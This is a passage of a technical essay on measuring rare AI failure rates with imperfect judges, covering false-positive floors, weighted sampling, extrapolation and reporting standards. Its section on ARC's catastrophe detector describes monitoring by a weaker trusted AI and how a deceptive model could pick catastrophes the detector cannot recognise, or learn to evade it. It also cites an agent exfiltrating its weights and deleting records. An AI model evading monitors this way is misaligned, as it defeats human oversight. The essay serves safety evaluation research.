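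Careful human labels also contain errors. Dobi and colleagues compared labels from trained reviewers and language models with labels from policy experts. In one policy area, a panel of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. Since a rate can't be negative, the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items, though the test set may have been harder than ordinary content. A majority vote of three reviewers did only 1.9 points better than one reviewer.

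A larger gain is possible if the tester can confine failures to a small region of outputs or inputs. Call the region R, and let f_R and f_rest be the judge's false-positive rates inside and outside it. When failures are rare overall, the total probability of a false alarm is at most

f_R · P(R) + f_rest · (1 − P(R))

If nothing outside R can be a failure, the tester can ignore every flag there, and the second term disappears. With a deployment probability P(R) of 10⁻⁵ and an f_R of 5%, the floor is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 2,000 times lower than the original judge's floor, even though this judge's error rate is 50 times higher.

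Correcting for the judge's errors also becomes practical. If θ is 10⁻⁶ and all the failures are in R, a tenth of the cases in R are failures. A judge with a false-positive rate f_R of 5% and a miss rate m of 20% flags 12.5% of the cases in R, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.075/0.75, or 10%. With 500 labelled non-failures from R, the uncertainty in f_R adds a relative error of only about 13%. A similar correction without the region needed more than 10¹¹ labels.

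This works only if there are no failures outside the region. The estimate misses any failure outside it, however accurate the judge is. If the tester samples outside the region to check, the original problem returns, because the judge still flags one acceptable case in a thousand there. Drawing the region around failures that testers have already found isn't a good reason to rule out failures elsewhere, so the tester needs something like the permission system in the earlier database example.

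### When the judge chooses where to look

Some methods use the judge's labels to decide where to sample next, so the judge's mistakes can also affect the search. Kim and colleagues learn which versions of a maths problem cause failures by comparing the model's answers with those given by a formula. Suppose the formula were wrong whenever one blank in the problem had a particular value. The model's correct answers to those versions would count as failures, so the method would sample those versions heavily and produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong failure rate.

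Label errors are a realistic concern because GSM8K, the benchmark behind these problems, contained some. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier researchers who corrected them still found that leading models failed about 0.1% of the time. When failures are that rare, a few wrong labels can greatly change the measured failure rate.

Clusters also make the labels easier to check. Reading a few of gpt-oss-20b's failures with the fraction 2/7 is enough to confirm that the model miscalculated, which supports most of the estimate for the juggling problem. The other failures would need separate checks.

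A search guided by a graded score is more prone to this problem because it favours any output that scores highly, whether or not it is a real failure. The earlier story that repeated "ru" dozens of times is an example.

### A production system with imperfect labels

Pinterest combines weighted sampling with an imperfect judge every day. Its system, described by Dobi and colleagues, selects each piece of content with a probability roughly proportional to its views times a risk score from a separate model. A language model then labels the selected content, and weights correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. With the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

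The study also works out what happens when the judge is more accurate on some content than on other content. With enough samples, the weighted estimate approaches

(1 − m̄)θ + f̄(1 − θ)

where θ is the share of views that went to violating content. Here f̄ is the false-positive rate averaged over views of acceptable content, and m̄ is the miss rate averaged over views of violating content. Choosing riskier content to label doesn't reduce f̄, so this confirms the earlier point that reweighting keeps the false alarms.

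The measured value of f also depends on the mix of content used to test the judge. Suppose 1% of acceptable views involve risky-looking content, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of those views and 0.01% of the rest. The average false-positive rate, f̄, is then about 0.02%. If the tester measures the judge on a set where half the acceptable content looks risky, the rate appears to be about 0.5%, or 25 times too high, and subtracting it could easily make the corrected estimate negative. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by having people label a random part of the weighted sample and applying the same weights when they calculate the judge's error rates.

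They also watch for individual items that influence the estimate too much. When the measured rate jumps, the system labels the same items again, and experts review the flagged ones that affect the estimate most. That would help with the false alarm that adds 10⁻² in the earlier example.

In a simulation, raising the risk score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%. But it also made the confidence interval 2.9 times wider, because a few items had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

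Dobi and colleagues find that daily changes in many policy areas come more from labelling quality and shifts in topic than from sampling error. When labelling quality is the main problem, they improve the judge's instructions and have people check selected items, because more labels alone don't help.

Pinterest's experience is useful evidence that the combination works in practice, but we can't tell how well it would work at a rate of 10⁻⁶, because Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential and the simulation used a rate of about 0.5%.

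### Extrapolating below the floor

Extrapolation can give a good estimate of a failure rate far below f, because the tester uses the judge only where failures are common. Suppose the true failure rate falls tenfold with each step from an amplified model to the original. It is 10% at the first point, 1% at the second and 10⁻⁶ at the original. The judge flags 8.09% of outputs at the first point and 0.90% at the second. Extending a line through the logs of those two rates gives an estimate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the original.

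That is only 40% too high, even though the judge's false-positive rate is a thousand times θ. False alarms make up about 1% of the flags at the first point and 11% at the second, so they change the slope only slightly. In ALE's secret-token batch, where the parser found 124 failures, a judge with this error rate would have raised about one false alarm.

But this works only if the false-positive rate stays low on the amplified outputs. If that rate were 5% at the first point, the judge would flag 12.5% of outputs there, and the line would give an estimate of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the original model, just over four times too low. A miss rate that changes along the path would also bend the line.

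Counting failures directly with the same judge would give a rate of about 10⁻³, so the extrapolated estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ would look 700 times too low even though it is quite accurate. The tester would need a much better judge to confirm the estimate by counting.

The published checks on short expressions avoided this problem by using a parser. Reichherzer and colleagues directly counted rates as low as a few in 100,000, so the parser can't have wrongly flagged more than that for those models and prompts.

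A direct count can reveal some errors in an extrapolation, but not label errors that affect both. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's post describes a model that calls its user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon", so extrapolating from it gives an insult rate of about one in a million. That is 11 times too low, and a large enough direct count would show the error.

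If the judge didn't recognise "buffoon" as an insult, however, the direct count would agree with the extrapolation, and both would be wrong. Pernice and Aranguri used the same judge and rubric for every response, including the 100,000 answers per request that served as the reference. So agreement between the count and the extrapolation would show that the line predicts the judge's labels, but not that those labels are right.

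### When the method needs an exact rule

Activation-based methods estimate a probability without finding a failing example, so they need a mathematical rule for J. Such a rule is easy to write when the failure is a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that such failures are unrealistic, because a developer worried about one token could block it. The failures that concern them involve long outputs or actions in the world.

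Their "buggy code" example shows how to write a rule for a more realistic failure. Code counts as buggy if GPT-4 answers YES. This definition is exact only if the tester also fixes the GPT-4 version, the prompt and the method for selecting tokens.

Suppose GPT-4 answers YES for 1% of correct programs. A model that never writes a bug would then have a P(J) of 1%, and a perfect estimation method would return 1%. Weighted sampling often misses false alarms by luck, but an activation-based method might include even those that no search could find. **Improving the estimator makes it more faithful to the judge, including the judge's mistakes.**

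Testers can avoid such false alarms by defining catastrophe very strictly, as Wu and Hilton recommend for detecting deceptive models. For example, a tester might count only sessions in which an agent copies its own weights to an outside server and then deletes the record of doing so. An ordinary session would almost never meet this definition. But neither would a session in which the agent caused a catastrophe in some other way, so a low estimate would be weak evidence of safety.

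### How reliable a catastrophe detector must be

ARC wants to apply these methods to much less specific harms, using a catastrophe detector to classify outputs. ARC's tail-risk essay assumes that this detector has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that a model can be useful while almost never triggering it. ARC didn't know how to build such a detector when it wrote the essay.

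ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine what a stronger model proposes to do. The weaker AI could take more time, question the stronger model about each part of the proposal, and run experiments to check the answers. It could also flag anything it didn't understand.

ARC thinks a detector could be useful even if it missed most catastrophes. ARC expects a deceptive model to occasionally attempt one by mistake during testing. Any chance of catching the attempt would make that model more likely than a well-meaning one to trigger the detector. In one of ARC's examples, an AI guards a diamond, and a skilled robber who tampers with the sensors gets caught perhaps once in a trillion times. ARC hopes a good enough estimation method could detect even a probability that small.

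If the detector has exactly zero chance of recognising certain catastrophes, a deceptive model that knows which ones can choose those and look harmless.

The argument for a weak detector also requires an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose a deceptive model attempts a catastrophe once in 10,000 test cases and the detector catches one attempt in a million, so the probability of a real detection in each test case is 10⁻¹⁰. If a well-meaning model triggers the detector by accident more often than that, false alarms will hide the difference between the two models. This is the original floor, f/(1 − m). The fraction of attempts caught, 1 − m, is now 10⁻⁶, so the floor rises to a million times f.

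ARC acknowledges that false alarms, which it compares to images designed to fool image classifiers, could make the two kinds of model indistinguishable. Flagging everything the detector can't interpret would probably make the problem worse. Developers might reduce it by training the model to propose only actions the detector can interpret.

A detector that is good enough to measure an existing model may not be good enough to train a new one. If developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, it may learn to cause catastrophes that the detector never flags.

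A detector that reasons at length or runs experiments should make fewer mistakes, but it also makes estimation harder, because the estimation method has to account for everything the detector might do. A simple detector avoids this problem, but it might also use little enough compute to run on every output in deployment, where developers could block whatever it flags. Estimating the probability in advance would still help if blocking an output was dangerous.

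ARC hasn't made detectors a priority because it thinks estimation is more likely than detection to prove unsolvable. It hopes to build a better detector by examining the model's internal reasons for an action. Ideally, this would distinguish an action that looks harmless because it is harmless from one that looks harmless because the model chose it to look that way.

### Choosing a definition

The table compares four common ways to define a failure.

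| Definition | Example | Might count by mistake | Might leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser rule | A plain comparison of two secret tokens | Very little | Unsafe comparisons written differently |
| Executable test | Working code that fails a security test | Safe code that fails for another reason | Unsafe code that the test doesn't exercise |
| Fixed text | One exact sentence of dangerous instructions | Almost nothing | The same instructions in other words |
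| Rubric | An answer that a language model scores at 0.75 or more for harm | Harmless answers that resemble harmful ones | Subtle or disguised harm |

A precise definition can still leave out many real failures. In the secret-token task, Reichherzer and colleagues' parser flags `==` or `!=` between the two token variables, without function calls. It would miss `all(a == b for a, b in zip(expected, supplied))`, which can also leak information because it stops at the first difference.

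The definition of a failure was based on what the amplified models wrote in place of the secure code. This is sensible because it catches the most common form of failure in those models. But the definition will probably miss any form that doesn't appear in their outputs. A direct count on the original model wouldn't reveal the omission, because the parser would ignore those failures there too.

Their executable test has a different limitation. It counts a program as a failure only if the program passes two tests of ordinary function and then fails the security test, so it misses insecure code that also mishandles an ordinary file. Excluding such code makes sense if users would discard broken code, but the result is the probability of working, insecure code, which is lower than the probability of insecure code overall.

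Sometimes the tester can choose a definition that errs in only one direction. **If J contains every intended failure, P(J) is at least θ, so an upper bound on P(J) is also an upper bound on θ.** For a coding agent that might destroy a production database, J could be every session in which the agent sends the database any delete command. A program can check this from the logs almost without error. If the upper bound on P(J) is 10⁻⁶, then destructive deletions have a probability of at most 10⁻⁶, and nobody has to judge which deletions were mistakes. (The logs have to record every way that the agent could destroy the data.)

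Such a broad definition may include many harmless cases. If one session in 1,000 involves a legitimate deletion, the upper bound can't be below 10⁻³. The tester could exclude deletions that a user clearly requested, but someone or something would then have to judge which deletions qualify, and could make mistakes.

If instead every case in J is an intended failure, P(J) is at most θ. For example, the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence is a lower bound on θ. Angell and colleagues replace the sentence with a judge, which also counts other wordings. But the judge can raise false alarms, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

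Estimating the failure probability under both a narrow and a broad definition would often be more informative than using either alone. Suppose the estimates are 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the narrow definition and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the broad one. Apart from sampling error, θ lies between them. More samples won't narrow that 250-fold range, but deciding how to treat the cases that only the broad definition includes might. Few security tests bound the true rate in this way. The YAML test can flag safe code and miss unsafe code, so its failure rate could be above or below the rate of exploitable programs.

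### Judging amplified outputs

A judge's accuracy measured on ordinary outputs may not hold for amplified ones, which can be quite different. For example, strong steering may make answers blunter or less coherent. In tests of sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues counted an answer only if the judge scored it at least 50 out of 100 on both coherence and the unwanted trait. This should exclude most nonsense, but the same language model gave both scores, so the errors in the two scores may be related.

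Measuring accuracy on the amplified batch is better, but the tester should also weight the errors. The relevant miss rate is

m = Σ w · 1(real failure that the judge missed) / Σ w · 1(real failure)

Suppose people read a whole batch and find 100 real failures. Ninety are blunt, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, and the judge misses nine of them. The other ten are hedged, each with a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁵, and the judge misses six. The judge misses 15% of the failures but 55% of their total weight, because the original model writes hedged failures much more often than blunt ones. The estimate is therefore 55% too low rather than 15%.

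Even this correction is imprecise, since missing six out of ten is consistent with a miss rate from 26% to 88%. It also can't account for kinds of failure that the amplified model never produced. Still, it shows that people should start by checking the outputs with the largest weights, including those that the judge passed.

The YAML tests show that accuracy on amplified outputs can be misleading. Reversing the training should have made the unsafe loader more common, so most of the amplified failures were probably the kind the tester wanted to count. But none of the 13 failures counted directly at steps 8 and 9 was of that kind. Someone who read only the amplified failures could therefore have wrongly concluded that the test was accurate.

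### What a report should state

An estimate of a rare failure probability is hard to interpret without the following information.

- The model version, the inputs and the sampling settings, and whether the estimate applies to one prompt or to a whole distribution of them.
- The exact definition of J, including the judge's version, instructions and cut-off score. If J contains every intended failure, or contains nothing else, the report should say so and explain why.
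- The judge's false-positive and miss rates, how many labelled cases they come from, and whether those cases were ordinary or amplified. If nobody has shown that f is well below the estimate, readers need to know.
- The proposal, the share of ordinary cases, the number of draws and the largest possible weight.
- The number of judged failures behind the estimate, how much of the total weight comes from the largest few, and how many of them people read.
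- Whether the figure is a best estimate or an upper bound, and which assumptions it depends on. For an extrapolation, this includes how far the line extends beyond the measured rates and whether the direct counts used the same judge.
- Any choices the testers made after seeing results. Reichherzer and colleagues disclose, for example, that they set the size of one direct count after an interim look at the failures.

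A short report on a fictional model might read:

> We estimate a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁷ that the model, given this prompt at temperature 1, writes an answer that our judge flags as harmful. The relative standard error is about 10%, based on 100 flagged answers among 1,000 weighted samples. Two people read all 1,000 answers, confirmed every flag and found no harmful answers that the judge had missed. The estimate assumes that the amplified model can produce every important kind of harmful answer. Without that assumption, our best evidence is that the judge flagged none of 10,000 answers from the original model, which puts the probability of a flagged answer below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Neither figure includes harmful answers that the judge and both readers would fail to recognise.
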